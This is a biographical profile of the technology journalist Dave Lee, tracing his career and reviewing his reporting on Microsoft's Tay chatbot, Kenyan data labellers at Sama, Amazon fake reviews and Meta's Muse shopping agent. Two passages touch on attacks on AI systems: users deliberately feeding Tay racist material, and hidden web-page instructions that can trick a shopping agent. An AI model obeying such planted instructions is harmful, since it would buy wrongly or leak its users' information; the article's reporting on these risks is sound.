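# Dave Lee, technology journalist: from the BBC and the Financial Times to Bloomberg Opinion

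## Who Dave Lee is and the posts he has held

Dave Lee is a British journalist in New York who writes a technology column for Bloomberg Opinion, the commentary section of the financial news and data company Bloomberg. Before becoming a columnist in 2023, he reported on Silicon Valley companies from San Francisco for nearly eight years, first for the BBC and then for the Financial Times (FT). Artificial intelligence has since become the main subject of his column. Other public figures share his name, and the trade press has sometimes called him David Lee, so the surest way to identify his work is by his sequence of employers.

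### From a student newspaper to the BBC

Lee founded The Linc, a student newspaper at the University of Lincoln, in 2007 and edited it until 2008. The Linc reports that it won more prizes than any other entrant at the university's own students' union media awards in 2008, where Lee was named Editor of the Year. His first opportunities in journalism came through his personal blog.

Lee described how he started in journalism in *The New Online Journalists #7* (2010), part of an Online Journalism Blog series on recent graduates who had gone into online work. Press Gazette, the trade magazine of British journalism, gave him a work placement. He said the magazine would not normally have taken an undergraduate without professional qualifications, but Patrick Smith, who worked there, had seen his blog and liked it. At Press Gazette, Lee worked with Martin Stabe on several projects, including a blog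 about student journalism for the magazine's site. Stabe knew Nick Reynolds, a social media executive at the BBC, and Reynolds heard of Lee when the BBC needed a blogger.

Sources disagree about where Lee went to university. Chris Roush, in *FT hires Lee to cover tech in Silicon Valley*, a notice for the business journalism site Talking Biz News, calls him a graduate of the University of London. Roush repeated the sentence word for word when Lee next changed jobs, so the two notices count as one source. The evidence for the University of Lincoln is better. KANDO's *Mr Dave Lee*, a short biography from his years at the FT, lists him as a Lincoln graduate. In the 2010 interview, Lee talks about his course, which the blog's editor identifies in brackets as Lincoln's. He also talks about the student newspaper he set up and edited at university, which fits the history of The Linc. "London" looks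 like a slip for "Lincoln". Lee said the course gave him some law, some ethics and a sense of good practice, and that he learned most of the rest on the job.

Roush also lists London's Evening Standard and Press Gazette among the places where Lee worked. In the comments under the interview, Lee named both, along with the Guardian, Sky News and a local paper, the Hunts Post, as places where he had been "gathering experience" while he blogged. These were probably student placements, not staff jobs.

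His BBC career began in 2008. According to TV Newsroom's *Dave Lee*, a page of broadcasters' biographies, he started as co-editor of the BBC Internet Blog, where the corporation discussed its own work online. By the summer of 2010 he had moved to the newsroom, where he used material already gathered by the World Service, the BBC's international broadcaster, to write news and features for the BBC News website. He explained that this was partly to stop two sets of BBC journalists from chasing the same story.

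A freelance journalist who read the interview objected that this was armchair work. Lee conceded much of this, replying that 90 per cent or more of his job was making the best of other people's reporting online, and that it frustrated him daily that he so rarely produced anything original. Comparing himself with the reporters who sat near him, he wrote, "I'm not that good – yet." He had started a hyperlocal news blog, The Olympic Borough, in his own time, and within a few weeks he had sold stories from it to other outlets for several hundred pounds.

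Lee then held reporting jobs at the BBC. Roush lists breaking news reporter and sports reporter but gives no dates for either.

### San Francisco, for two employers

In 2015 Lee moved to San Francisco to cover technology for the BBC. He has described himself as both its Silicon Valley correspondent and its North America technology reporter. According to TV Newsroom, he ran the San Francisco team and reported for television, radio and the website. In *Farewell from Dave Lee*, published on his last day, he wrote that he had spent four and a half years in the post and referred to early 2020 as still to come, which suggests that he arrived around the middle of 2015 and left at the end of 2019. By then he had worked at the BBC for about eleven years.

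Lee has also reported on breaking news outside technology. On his blog, he lists the mass shootings in San Bernardino, Las Vegas and Uvalde, and wildfires in California. The San Bernardino (2015) and Las Vegas (2017) shootings happened while he was at the BBC, and the Uvalde school shooting (May 2022) while he was at the FT. A correspondent on the American west coast is often the nearest person an editor in London can send, whatever their specialism.

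He joined the FT in January 2020 as San Francisco correspondent, staying in the city where he already worked. His new beat was narrower. KANDO lists it as ecommerce and the gig economy, in which companies hand out work job by job through apps, usually to people who are not their employees. He followed Amazon, Uber and Airbnb most closely, and also wrote for FT Magazine about how new technology affects society.

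Lee's work that first year was highly commended, the rank below winner, in the Technology Journalist of the Year category at the British Press Awards of 2020. He still lists the commendation, which was only for his FT work, on his blog. The Society of Editors' *Congratulations to the winners of the Press Awards for 2020* reports that the judges, whom the society draws from the competing titles, praised his "probing work on the ethics of Big Tech". They singled out an investigation into Amazon reviewers and an interview with the chief executive of Uber. InPublishing's *Press Awards 2020* lists Alexi Mostrous of Tortoise and Stephanie Kirchgaessner of the Guardian as joint winners, with Lee the only other person the judges named in the category.

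The Uber interview points to another part of his record, his access to the people who run the industry. On his blog he names six interviewees:

- Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft
- Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon
- Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter
- Dara Khosrowshahi, chief executive of Uber
- Brian Chesky, chief executive of Airbnb
- Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web

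Three of the six people run the companies on his FT beat. The list is Lee's own and undated, so it is evidence of whom he has met, but not of what he learned from them.

### The move to Bloomberg, and from reporting to opinion

On 20 February 2023, Roush (2023) reported in *FT's Lee joining Bloomberg Opinion* that Bloomberg had hired Lee and that he would leave the FT the following month, after a little more than three years. ResponseSource's *Bloomberg appoints Dave Lee*, a notice for public relations professionals, gives his title as US technology columnist and mentions his move to New York. In late September 2026, Lee still introduced himself on his website as Bloomberg Opinion's technology columnist, above a column dated 24 September.

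The change of title, from reporter to columnist, mattered more than the change of employer. A reporter, or correspondent, finds out what has happened, checks it, and puts it to the people concerned. Editors expect reporters to keep personal opinion out of their stories, and the BBC holds its journalists to a formal duty of impartiality. A columnist regularly publishes signed arguments and judgements. The facts still have to be right, but readers come for the columnist's own opinion.

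One of his columns shows how the two jobs differ. In *Don't Throw Out the Keyboard in the AI Revolution* (2026), Lee wrote about a trend among technology start-ups of dictating to AI software instead of typing. He had emailed a technology executive, Harshith Vaddiparthy, to ask how reliable he found a coding tool made by the AI company Anthropic. According to the extract on Lee's blog, Vaddiparthy spoke his thoughts aloud, software turned them into a document, and he reviewed it before sending it. Lee questioned him about this and printed his defence that the software invented nothing and the point of view was his.

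All of that could have appeared in a news story. Lee then gives his own view, that Vaddiparthy is "kidding himself". He argues that a thought is only half a thought until someone has worked it into sentences, and he cites the historian David McCullough, who held that writing is thinking. A news reporter would have had to find someone else to make that criticism, but a columnist can make a contestable argument himself. Lee's argument is open to challenge, since Vaddiparthy did read and approve the text, and Lee does not explain in the extract why carefully revising a dictated draft should count for less than typing one.

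The line between reporting and commentary was never perfectly sharp, because broadcasters ask their correspondents to interpret events as well as describe them. Lee recalled in his BBC farewell that presenters used to introduce him as the man "to make sense of all that". He also made predictions in that article, but hedged them. After suggesting that the West might accept a Chinese lead in artificial intelligence as a consequence of its views on privacy, he added: "Or maybe not. We'll see." He was more definite in a column of September 2026, in which he asked whether AI companies would still need all their data centres if they deliberately slowed the development of their most capable systems. He wrote: "The answer is yes. And then some."

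Lee showed a taste for argument early. The freelancer who criticised him in 2010 had looked through his blog and complained that it was "very inclined to the cultured and contemplative opinion piece". Lee answered that the blog was for observation and critique, and that his reporting was elsewhere.

Lee still needs sources as a columnist, and his website invites readers with a story to contact him through Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Next to the invitation, he links to his ground rules for sourcing. Ground rules are the conditions a journalist and a source agree on before they talk, such as whether the journalist may quote the source and whether the quote may be attributed by name. Publishing them lets people read the terms before making contact, which is useful because the terms are easy to misunderstand, particularly for an employee who has never spoken to the press.

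### Bloomberg Opinion and how the columns reach readers

Bloomberg's main business is selling data and news to people in finance. Bloomberg Opinion, which publishes signed columns, is part of its media operation but separate from its news reporting. Lee's website lists six columns for Bloomberg Opinion from 3 to 24 September 2026, or about two a week, on subjects including a $2,000 iPhone and the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of the AI company Hugging Face.

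The columns appear first on Bloomberg's site. Some also run on the company's specialist services, which sell news and research to particular professions. His Bloomberg Government author page listed six columns between 20 November 2025 and 27 January 2026. Several would clearly interest people who deal with Washington, such as "A White House Power Grab on AI Would Be a Huge Mistake", but others, like one on AI and the legacy of the Beatles, have no obvious connection with government. The keyboard column ran on Bloomberg Law, the service for lawyers, where non-subscribers can read only the opening paragraphs.

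On these services, readers can mistake Lee's opinion columns for news. The Bloomberg Government page has "Bloomberg News" under his name, although he works for the opinion section. The headlines are a better guide, because each ends with a colon and his name to mark the piece as one person's view.

Bloomberg also licenses its articles to other outlets through its syndication service, Bloomberg Media Distribution. This can bring a column to people who don't subscribe to Bloomberg. Republished columns often carry a new headline and a later date, so anyone tracing when Lee made a particular argument needs the original.

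Lee also makes videos and appears on podcasts. His website has separate sections for video, television and livestreams, and in September 2026 it featured a short film about a new iPhone that he had made for Bloomberg Opinion's TikTok account. He was a guest on *Media Masters* in 2019 and on Cathy White's *A Brief Coffee With...* in September 2026, when he talked about his work at Bloomberg and the career that led to it. He posts a paragraph or two of his columns on his own pages and links to Bloomberg for the rest.

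## Reporting from San Francisco for the BBC and the Financial Times

### From product launches to company conduct

When Lee arrived in San Francisco in 2015, he expected to spend his time watching for the next big invention. Start-ups were reaching valuations of $1 billion one after another, and many people told him he would soon be covering the collapse of a bubble. He thought they were wrong, and still did when he wrote his farewell article at the end of 2019. But he had not foreseen a change in where the news came from. Lee wrote that technology companies made the news in the first half of the decade by announcing products in keynote speeches, while in the second half it came from people who complained in public about how the companies behaved.

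His three examples were women who described misogyny and abuse at Uber, activists who protested against Google's military work, and whistleblowers who told the press about privacy violations at Facebook. He did not name the cases, but most readers would have recognised them. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, an engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at Uber, and the company's chief executive resigned that June. In 2018 Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The same year, Christopher Wylie revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users.

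Lee admitted that the change took some getting used to. He would report on Google's latest phone one day and on its cover-up of an executive's sexual misconduct the next. Two of his interviews with Radio New Zealand reflect the change. In October 2015 he talked about Silicon Valley as a centre of innovation, and in August 2018 about the decision by Facebook, Apple and other companies to remove material from Infowars, the website of the broadcaster Alex Jones. Stories about conduct also need different sources. A reporter has to find people willing to talk, because a company hiding misconduct won't provide the facts and executives that it would for a phone launch.

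In a 2019 interview on the *Media Masters* podcast, Lee argued that growing "tech cynicism" was stifling innovation. He also discussed the difficulty of maintaining a working relationship with the technology giants while holding them to account. His argument about cynicism is in tension with his farewell article, because public distrust of the companies helped the complaints he listed there get attention. The two are compatible if he meant suspicion of anything new rather than anger about particular wrongs. He had not become a cynic himself, and in the farewell he said he still believed that the internet, at its purest, should make the world smaller and safer.

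### Tay, the chatbot that learned from strangers

Two of Lee's BBC stories dealt with how AI systems learn, years before AI became his main subject. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot for people aged 18 to 24 that was designed to learn from its conversations with people. Some users fed it racist material, and Tay was soon posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours.

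Lee covered Microsoft's apology in the BBC's *Tay* (2016). Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said the company was "deeply sorry" and would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. He blamed a coordinated attack by some users, but accepted that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight", since it had prepared for many kinds of abuse and missed this one. Dave Lee pointed out that Peter Lee did not say exactly what the weakness was. Without that detail, nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether Tay had a bug that engineers could fix or whether the problem was letting a chatbot learn from anyone who spoke to it.

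Lee thought Tay's views came from nurture, not nature, and compared the episode to teaching a Furby, a talking toy, to swear. He also discussed Microsoft's comparison with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot used by some 40 million people in China, and suggested that Western audiences behave differently when they can influence a chatbot. This is the weakest part of the article, because Chinese internet companies operate under heavy state censorship and XiaoIce's better record may be weak evidence of its users' temperament. By focusing so much on cruel users, Lee was also easier on Microsoft than the company was in its own apology, where it took full responsibility for failing to foresee the attack.

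### The people who label the images

Unlike Tay, which learned from whatever strangers typed, most AI systems of the time learned from training data, examples that people had prepared. In 2018 Lee went to Nairobi to meet some of those people. He wrote *Why Big Tech pays poor Kenyans to teach self-driving cars* for the BBC and presented a film version, *Meeting the Kenyans powering Silicon Valley's artificial intelligence*, for its technology programme Click.

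The article follows Brenda, a 26-year-old single mother from Kibera, a huge slum in Nairobi. She worked for Samasource, a San Francisco company with an office on the other side of the city. In each eight-hour shift she repeated the same steps:

1. She loaded an image, such as a photograph of a street.
2. She used the mouse to trace around almost everything in it, including people, cars, road signs and lane markings.
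3. She tagged each shape with what it was. For the sky, she also specified whether it was cloudy or bright.
4. She zoomed in to make sure that she had not tagged a single pixel incorrectly.
5. A superior checked the result and sent it back if it was not good enough.

A developer of self-driving cars needs millions of these images. During training, the system predicts what each part of a picture contains, and the training software compares the prediction with the worker's labels and adjusts the system's internal settings to bring the next prediction closer. After enough rounds, the system can identify a pedestrian on a street that wasn't in its training images, and other software in the car uses that information to decide when to brake. Single pixels matter because a careless outline trains the system on the wrong edge.

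Brenda had more than 1,000 colleagues in the same building. About 75 per cent of the workers came from the slum, and just over half were women. Samasource's clients included Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and Yahoo, though most clients did not like to discuss what the work was for. Many recruits had grown up with smartphones and had never used a desktop computer, so a teacher in Kibera, Gideon Ngeno, ran a basic course for about 25 students at a time. The course cost 500 Kenyan shillings, or around $5. It had once been free, but Lee heard that attendance was poor until students had to pay.

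Samasource recruited people who earned about $2 a day or less from odd or dangerous jobs, and paid them around $9 a day. Lee called this an improvement "but still a pittance for Silicon Valley". Leila Janah, who founded the company in 2008, agreed that the labour was cheap for clients, but argued that much higher pay would distort the local labour market and raise the cost of housing and food where the workers lived. A thousand or so salaries seem unlikely to do that in a city of more than four million people, although the effect might be larger within one neighbourhood. Competition is a more convincing reason for the low pay, since a client can move labelling work to another country to save a little on each image.

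Lee was impressed by Samasource's treatment of women. He listed a lactation room, up to 90 days of maternity leave and flexible shifts, and called the company a stand-out example of inclusivity, "not just in Kenya, but globally". He was more critical of the work, which he found boring, repetitive and never-ending. Away from the cameras, some staff told him that pressure to hit targets led to fewer breaks. None of the workers he saw had proper ergonomic support, which Samasource promised to work on.

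He also asked Janah what would happen to the workers if machines learned to produce the data themselves. She replied that machines were much further behind than most people realised and that the industry would need training data "for a long time".

### What happened to Samasource

Samasource later shortened its name to Sama and became a profit-making company. The best evidence on whether its jobs reduced poverty comes from a randomised trial by two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar. According to Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, they followed 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those given the training and a referral for a job at Sama earned 37 per cent more a month than the comparison group, and the women among them earned 60 per cent more. Those given only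 the training had gained nothing after two and a half years.

The trial supports Janah's claim that the work raised incomes, but it suggests that comparing $2 with $9 exaggerates the gain, because some applicants would have found better work without Sama and a referral did not guarantee a job. The benefit came from the job rather than the skills, which is awkward for a company that presented itself as a first step to something better. Lee had reported a company survey in which around 84 per cent of former employees went on to more formal work or higher education. Vota notes that a 2016 audit found that only 32 per cent of the alumni Sama sampled had completed its follow-up survey. People who are doing well may be more willing to answer, so the true share could be lower.

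Researchers who spent longer inside Sama found problems that Lee's article had not mentioned. For *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), a team visited three Sama centres in Kenya and Uganda in April and May 2023 and interviewed 46 workers and managers. Sama arranged most of the interviews, so the team also found and spoke to current and former workers independently. Sama estimated a living wage in Kenya at 27,469 shillings (about $201) a month. One worker's payslip showed base pay of 23,805 shillings (about $173), and another worker said newcomers started on 20,000. Over 22 working days, $173 comes to just under $8 a day, less than the figure Lee had given five years earlier, though the shilling had since lost value against the dollar. Managers said everyone reached the living wage when bonuses and benefits were included.

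Job insecurity was at least as serious a problem as pay. Senior managers told the team that most employees were on yearly contracts, but most of the workers the team met had contracts of one or three months, and some had contracts of only a week. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay, sometimes for months. Workers who missed their targets could end up doing unpaid overtime.

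The findings also undercut Lee's praise for the company's treatment of women. Workers told Muldoon and colleagues that managers let pregnant employees' contracts expire shortly before their due dates to avoid paying maternity leave, and that some male managers demanded sex in return for jobs. Lee had described the benefits the company offered, and a short visit could not easily have revealed who received them.

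Muldoon and colleagues do not present Sama as unusually bad, and workers who had been at rival firms thought it was among the better employers in the region. In response to the findings, Sama raised base pay to the living wage, made 12 months the standard contract, stopped using screen-monitoring software and began a campaign against sexual harassment. Fairwork, the research project behind the study, scores employers out of ten on working conditions, and Sama's score rose from zero in August 2023 to five in December.

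By then Sama was in trouble over content moderation, which means reviewing posts and removing those that break the rules. Facebook had hired it to label data in 2017, the year before Lee's visit, although Lee did not name Facebook among its clients. Lee's colleagues at the FT, Criddle and Murgia (2023), followed up his BBC story in *Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama*, reporting that within two years the Nairobi office was also moderating content. Sama gave up moderation in January 2023 and cut around 200 staff. The newsletter Platformer, in *The content moderation problem that isn't going away*, noted that another contractor, Cognizant, had already stopped doing this work, and concluded that nobody had a good answer to the workers' suffering.

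Former moderators took Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, to court in 2022 over low wages and poor mental health support. Sama continued to label data for Meta, and in February 2026 its workers told journalists that they had been watching private and sexual footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Meta ended the contract about two months later, as Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) recounts, though the timing does not prove that the complaints were the reason. Kenya's data protection regulator had opened an investigation into the glasses by the end of March, according to HapaKenya (2026), which also reports that the people suing over the earlier work want more than $1.6 billion.

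WHIO reported in April that losing the contract put 1,108 jobs at risk in Nairobi. In November, Time (2026) reported that Sama was liquidating. Janah, who died in 2020, was right that the industry would need people to label data for years. Lee's question about what would happen if the work dried up was still a good one, but the immediate threat turned out to be dependence on a single client.

Liquidation may make it harder for the moderators to get compensation from Sama. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a campaign by The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The group objects that workers have to pursue a contractor while the client benefits from their labour. Conditions elsewhere in the industry have not obviously improved. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that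 members of Kenya's Data Labelers Association are campaigning for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh secrecy agreements, and that many data labelers still earn just a few dollars a day.

### Four predictions from December 2019

Lee ended his farewell article with predictions for the 2020s, including that the public would look much harder at how running social networks harms people. He cited investigations by the technology site The Verge into how moderating violent and abusive material harmed poorly paid workers, and wrote: "The 'digital sweatshop' is here". He was right, and Sama became one of the best-known examples. He did not mention Sama in that passage, although Sama's Nairobi office, which he had visited, was already moderating Facebook posts.

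He also wrote that the US trade regulator would probably move early in 2020 to stop Facebook from combining its apps more closely. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2020 to make Facebook sell Instagram and WhatsApp. The trial did not begin until April 2025, when Platformer wrote that the government's case was "only getting harder to prove". In November 2025 the judge, James Boasberg, ruled for Meta. Lee had warned readers not to expect Silicon Valley to "roll over", and that warning held up better than his suggestion that the technology giants might have to atone.

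His "ultimate prediction" was that a growing divide between the West and China would be the defining technology story of the next five years. He thought it could lead to the internet literally separating, as the United States and its allies rejected Chinese networking equipment on security grounds. Much of what he predicted about equipment came true. In July 2020 Britain ordered phone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and in November 2022 the United States banned approvals of new Huawei devices. The trend was already visible when Lee wrote, because Washington had restricted American sales to Huawei in May 2019. The internet has not split in two, despite China's censorship. Generative AI, which produces text and images on request, has at least as strong a claim to be the defining story of those five years after the release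 of ChatGPT in November 2022. Lee's article mentioned AI only in connection with China.

There he suggested that different views on personal privacy would probably help China overtake the West in AI. As of late 2026, China has not done so. The strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind, though they lead among models that anyone can download and run.

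Lee's reasoning made some sense in 2019, when facial recognition was a prominent use of AI and a government with few privacy limits could collect faces on a large scale. But the language models that later dominated the field were trained largely on text from the public web, which American companies collected without asking permission. The models also required advanced chips, and from October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to those chips.

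### Amazon's reviewers and Alexa at the Financial Times

Lee's FT beat centred on Amazon, Uber and Airbnb. All three run marketplaces in which the company sets the rules and other people do much of the selling, driving or hosting, so reporting on them often means finding out whether the rules work.

The investigation into Amazon reviewers that the Press Awards judges praised was almost certainly the one the FT published in September 2020 and the NZ Herald republished. The FT found suspicious activity by nine of the ten highest-ranked reviewers on Amazon's British site. In August alone, the top reviewer had given five stars to £15,000 worth of products, an average of one product every four hours. Most of the products came from little-known Chinese brands. He appeared to have sold many of the same goods on eBay as "unused" and "unopened", making nearly £20,000 since June. He denied posting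 reviews for payment and said the eBay goods were duplicates.

The investigation also found that sellers recruited reviewers through social networks and messaging apps, sometimes with automated chatbots. A reviewer chose a product, bought it on Amazon, posted a five-star review and uploaded proof of it. The seller then refunded the full price, usually through PayPal, and sometimes paid the reviewer extra. Because the purchase was real, Amazon marked the review as a "verified purchase", a label it had introduced to reduce fakes. The creator of one chatbot said it had processed more than 16,000 five-star reviews in a year.

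Sellers had a strong reason to pay, because good reviews raise a product in Amazon's rankings and help it earn the automatically awarded "Amazon's Choice" badge. Amazon said it used AI and user reports to catch abuse. But by early August a customer had emailed its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, about the top reviewer, and an employee had promised to investigate. Amazon removed some reviews then, but took no broader action until the FT published its findings. It then deleted about 20,000 reviews by seven of the ten reviewers. This does not prove that every review was dishonest, but it is better evidence of a problem than the article's most striking statistic, which came from Fakespot, a company whose business was detecting fake reviews. Fakespot estimated that 58 per cent of products on the British site had seemingly fake reviews in May.

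In March 2023, as Lee was leaving the FT, the paper published an article on Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Lee probably wrote it, given his beat, but Slashdot's *Amazon's Big Dreams for Alexa Fall Short*, which reproduces the opening, does not name the writer. More than a decade earlier, Bezos had sketched Alexa on a whiteboard as a new computing platform that people would control by voice and use to shop, run gadgets or read to their children. The FT found that Alexa had fallen short of that ambition and examined why, just as the industry was turning to generative AI as its next major technology.

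Amazon responded by rebuilding Alexa with generative AI. It announced an updated version in autumn 2023, but the new assistant, Alexa+, was still in early access in July 2025. A reviewer for Fortune (2025) found it "pretty good" after a few weeks of use, and thought it might have seemed very good if Amazon had released it soon after the announcement.

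## How AI became the main subject of his column

Lee joined Bloomberg a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI was already a big story when he became a columnist. At first he wrote about it alongside the social networks and online shops he had covered as a reporter. By September 2026, nearly everything on the front page of his website was about AI.

### From secretive chatbots to the Beatles

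Two columns that the Japan Times republished in July 2023 show the early mix of subjects. One was about Threads, the Twitter rival that Meta had just launched. Lee thought Meta would struggle to keep people interested if the posts lacked wit, personality and a taste of the real world. Threads did better than that suggests, with more than 400 million monthly users by August 2025, according to Meta, though a monthly count doesn't measure how interested they are.

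The other column, "Secretive chatbot developers are making a big mistake", was about AI. Lee argued that developers were becoming less open as their systems grew more sophisticated, and that this could make the systems worse and less safe. He had good grounds, since OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size and the details of its training data when it released the model that March. Outsiders could find a chatbot's mistakes by using it but had little means of tracing their causes. Lee wanted companies to disclose more before anyone pondered existential threats. That order is debatable, since people who fear such threats have at least as much reason as anyone to want to know how companies build their models.

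In May 2024 Lee turned to the effect of AI on journalism. OpenAI was paying publishers for the use of their articles, and his former employer, the FT, had signed a deal that April. In a column on these deals, which ran in the Taipei Times, Lee (2024) took up a proposal from the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis for a coalition of publishers to run a single platform. Any publisher could add its articles, and AI companies would pay according to use or some other agreed measure. Lee compared this with the Associated Press, which newspapers set up and paid for in 1846 to get reports of the Mexican-American War to readers in the north more quickly. He concluded that "those who create the content should control it".

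The comparison makes the proposal look a little stronger than it is. The newspapers of 1846 were sharing a cost, but Jarvis's coalition would be negotiating a price, and it would be weak without the largest publishers. Those publishers could get the best terms by negotiating alone, and several had already done so.

Lee was more relaxed about the use of AI in people's private lives. In November 2024 he wrote that "AI dating might actually not be so bad". He argued that apps such as Bumble and Hinge relied on basic algorithms that often led to superficial connections, and that AI might find better matches by analysing deeper information about people. The tools were still in development, so this was mostly a hope. One drawback is that people would have to give a dating company more intimate data to get better matches.

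In his preview of 2025, Lee predicted growing resistance to AI, and by February he was writing about how a Chinese AI model had affected the share price of Nvidia, the chipmaker. In December he asked whether AI was burnishing the Beatles' legacy or ruining it. A restored version of the *Anthology* documentary had appeared the week before, along with new mixes of two songs built on John Lennon's old home recordings. Engineers had used machine learning to separate Lennon's voice from the piano and tape noise. Much of the unease about "AI Beatles" comes from confusing this process with generating a voice he never recorded.

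### What the column counts show

Three lists give a rough idea of how often Lee writes about AI.

| List | Dates | Columns | On AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Times | July 2023 to April 2025 | 8 | 5 |
| Bloomberg Government | November 2025 to January 2026 | 6 | 3 (by title) |
| Lee's front page | 3 to 24 September 2026 | 6 | 5 |

These numbers are consistent with AI coming to dominate the column, but they do not prove it. At his September 2026 pace of about two columns a week, Lee would write around 100 a year, so 20 columns are a small part of his output since 2023. They are also not a random sample, because editors at the Japan Times chose pieces for their own readers, and the front page covers three weeks in which AI companies were calling for a slowdown and Meta was launching a major AI product.

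Counting titles can also miss columns related to AI. One of the three Bloomberg Government columns without AI in the title was "Apple's Talent Exodus Complicates Cook's Eventual Exit", from December 2025. The executives leaving Apple that week included John Giannandrea, who had run its AI work. Lee appears to have written about AI from his first summer as a columnist and, by 2026, to have also approached most other subjects, from shopping to the stock market, through it.

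### Harold goes shopping

Two of the September columns are about Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which carries out tasks for its user. Lee tried it and named his agent Harold. It organised his calendar, looked for good deals on Facebook Marketplace and, with his approval, bought things from Amazon. He called Muse "plainly the most impressive product Meta has released in years".

Amazon then blocked Muse. It had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from the assistant altogether, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). Meta had refused the requests, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026).

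Two days after news of the block, Lee published "I'm Using Meta's AI Agent and Amazon Can't Stand It". He expected the move to be the first of many by large technology companies trying to protect their "entrenched advantages" from agents. He argued that this hurts consumers, because the agent they choose is less useful if it cannot work with the services they already rely on. He concluded that the companies would have to find ways to cooperate or risk being forced to open up, presumably by courts or regulators.

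The way these agents work helps explain the dispute. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes web browsers with a built-in agent that, when told to book a trip, can visit travel sites, compare flights and buy the tickets. The agent acts as the user and works through the same links, buttons and forms, so a shop doesn't have to build anything special for it. This is convenient for the customer, but the shop may not know whether it is dealing with a person or another company's software.

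Amazon had already fought over this with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser could shop for its users. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Perplexity stopped using its agents on Amazon's site when Amazon asked, then resumed when it released Comet. Amazon argued that agents made shopping and customer service worse, and that outside agents must operate openly and coordinate with the businesses they deal with. Amazon's rules also banned robots and similar tools for gathering data.

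SiliconANGLE suggested another motive, that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising. Brands pay Amazon to put their products in front of shoppers, and an agent looking for the cheapest suitable kettle doesn't need to look at the adverts. Lee's phrase about entrenched advantages fits this explanation well.

Amazon's stated reasons could still be sound. An agent with access to someone's account is a security risk, because a dishonest seller can hide instructions in a web page that trick the agent into buying the wrong thing or giving away information. The privacy concern is also reasonable, because Meta makes most of its money from targeted advertising and would value a record of what people buy. But if the problem were a flaw in Muse, Amazon could ask Meta to fix it. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents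 from Google and OpenAI too, which suggests it objects to outside agents in general.

Amazon's own conduct weakens its case further. Its Buy for Me feature uses an AI agent to buy products from other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. The Information reports that some small retailers objected when their products appeared in Amazon's search results without their permission, and that the listings sometimes contained errors. Amazon said that businesses could opt out. By that standard, Amazon was entitled to opt out of Muse, and Meta should have agreed. But Amazon had not asked the retailers first, so it is in a poor position to complain about agents that use its site without permission.

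Lee is right that shoppers lose something in the short run, but it is less certain that they would be better off if Meta won. Harold searched Facebook Marketplace, which Meta owns, and a company that controls the agent can gradually steer purchases towards its own services or towards sellers who pay. Bishop describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying. Forcing Amazon to allow Muse would help consumers most if they could also switch easily from Muse to another agent.

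Lee has judged Amazon from the customer's side before. In February 2024 he wrote about a man suing the company because it had promised Prime subscribers films without adverts and then, he alleged, charged extra for them. Lee thought this was poor behaviour from a business that called itself customer-obsessed.

### The iPod comparison

On 23 September 2026, the day Lee's column on the block appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a pendant, due by Christmas, for using Muse away from a phone or computer. Lee wrote about it the next day, calling it "Tamagotchi-like" after the Japanese virtual pet of the 1990s, and argued that Muse could be to AI agents what the iPod was to MP3 players. Apple had refined a device that others invented and made it stylish enough for people with no interest in gadgets. Lee thought Meta had done the same with agents, and that the rewards "for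 reaching the non-nerds could be enormous".

The comparison is a good one, partly because it shows a problem for Meta. The first iPod, released in 2001, worked only with Apple's computers, which few people owned. Sales rose sharply after Apple made it work with Windows and opened an online store with songs from all the major record companies. To succeed as the iPod did, Muse will need access to services that Meta doesn't own, and the largest online shop in America had just blocked it.

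Wearable AI also has a poor record. Humane, a start-up founded by former Apple employees, released a $699 AI pin in 2024, and reviewers panned it. Within a year Humane had stopped selling the pin and agreed to sell most of its assets to HP. Meta has more money than Humane and a popular agent to build on, but it has to persuade people to wear its device after the trouble over private footage from its Ray-Ban glasses.

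### Betting on chips

Lee's most consistent argument about AI is that companies will keep buying chips whether or not the technology works as well as promised. He made it in February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones and seemed to need far less computing power. Investors reasoned that cheaper AI would mean fewer chip sales. Lee wrote that Nvidia lost almost half a trillion dollars in value on 27 January, though the true figure was closer to $600 billion.

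Three weeks later the shares had recovered, and Lee declared the panic over in a column that Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished. The big technology companies had not cut their spending plans. Elon Musk's xAI had just released Grok-3, a chatbot that appeared to be ahead of its rivals only 19 months after the company started from nothing. Lee attributed this to xAI's "enormous stockpile of Nvidia chips". Its data centre in Memphis had opened with 100,000 of them and might expand to a million. He concluded that building the best AI still depended on Nvidia.

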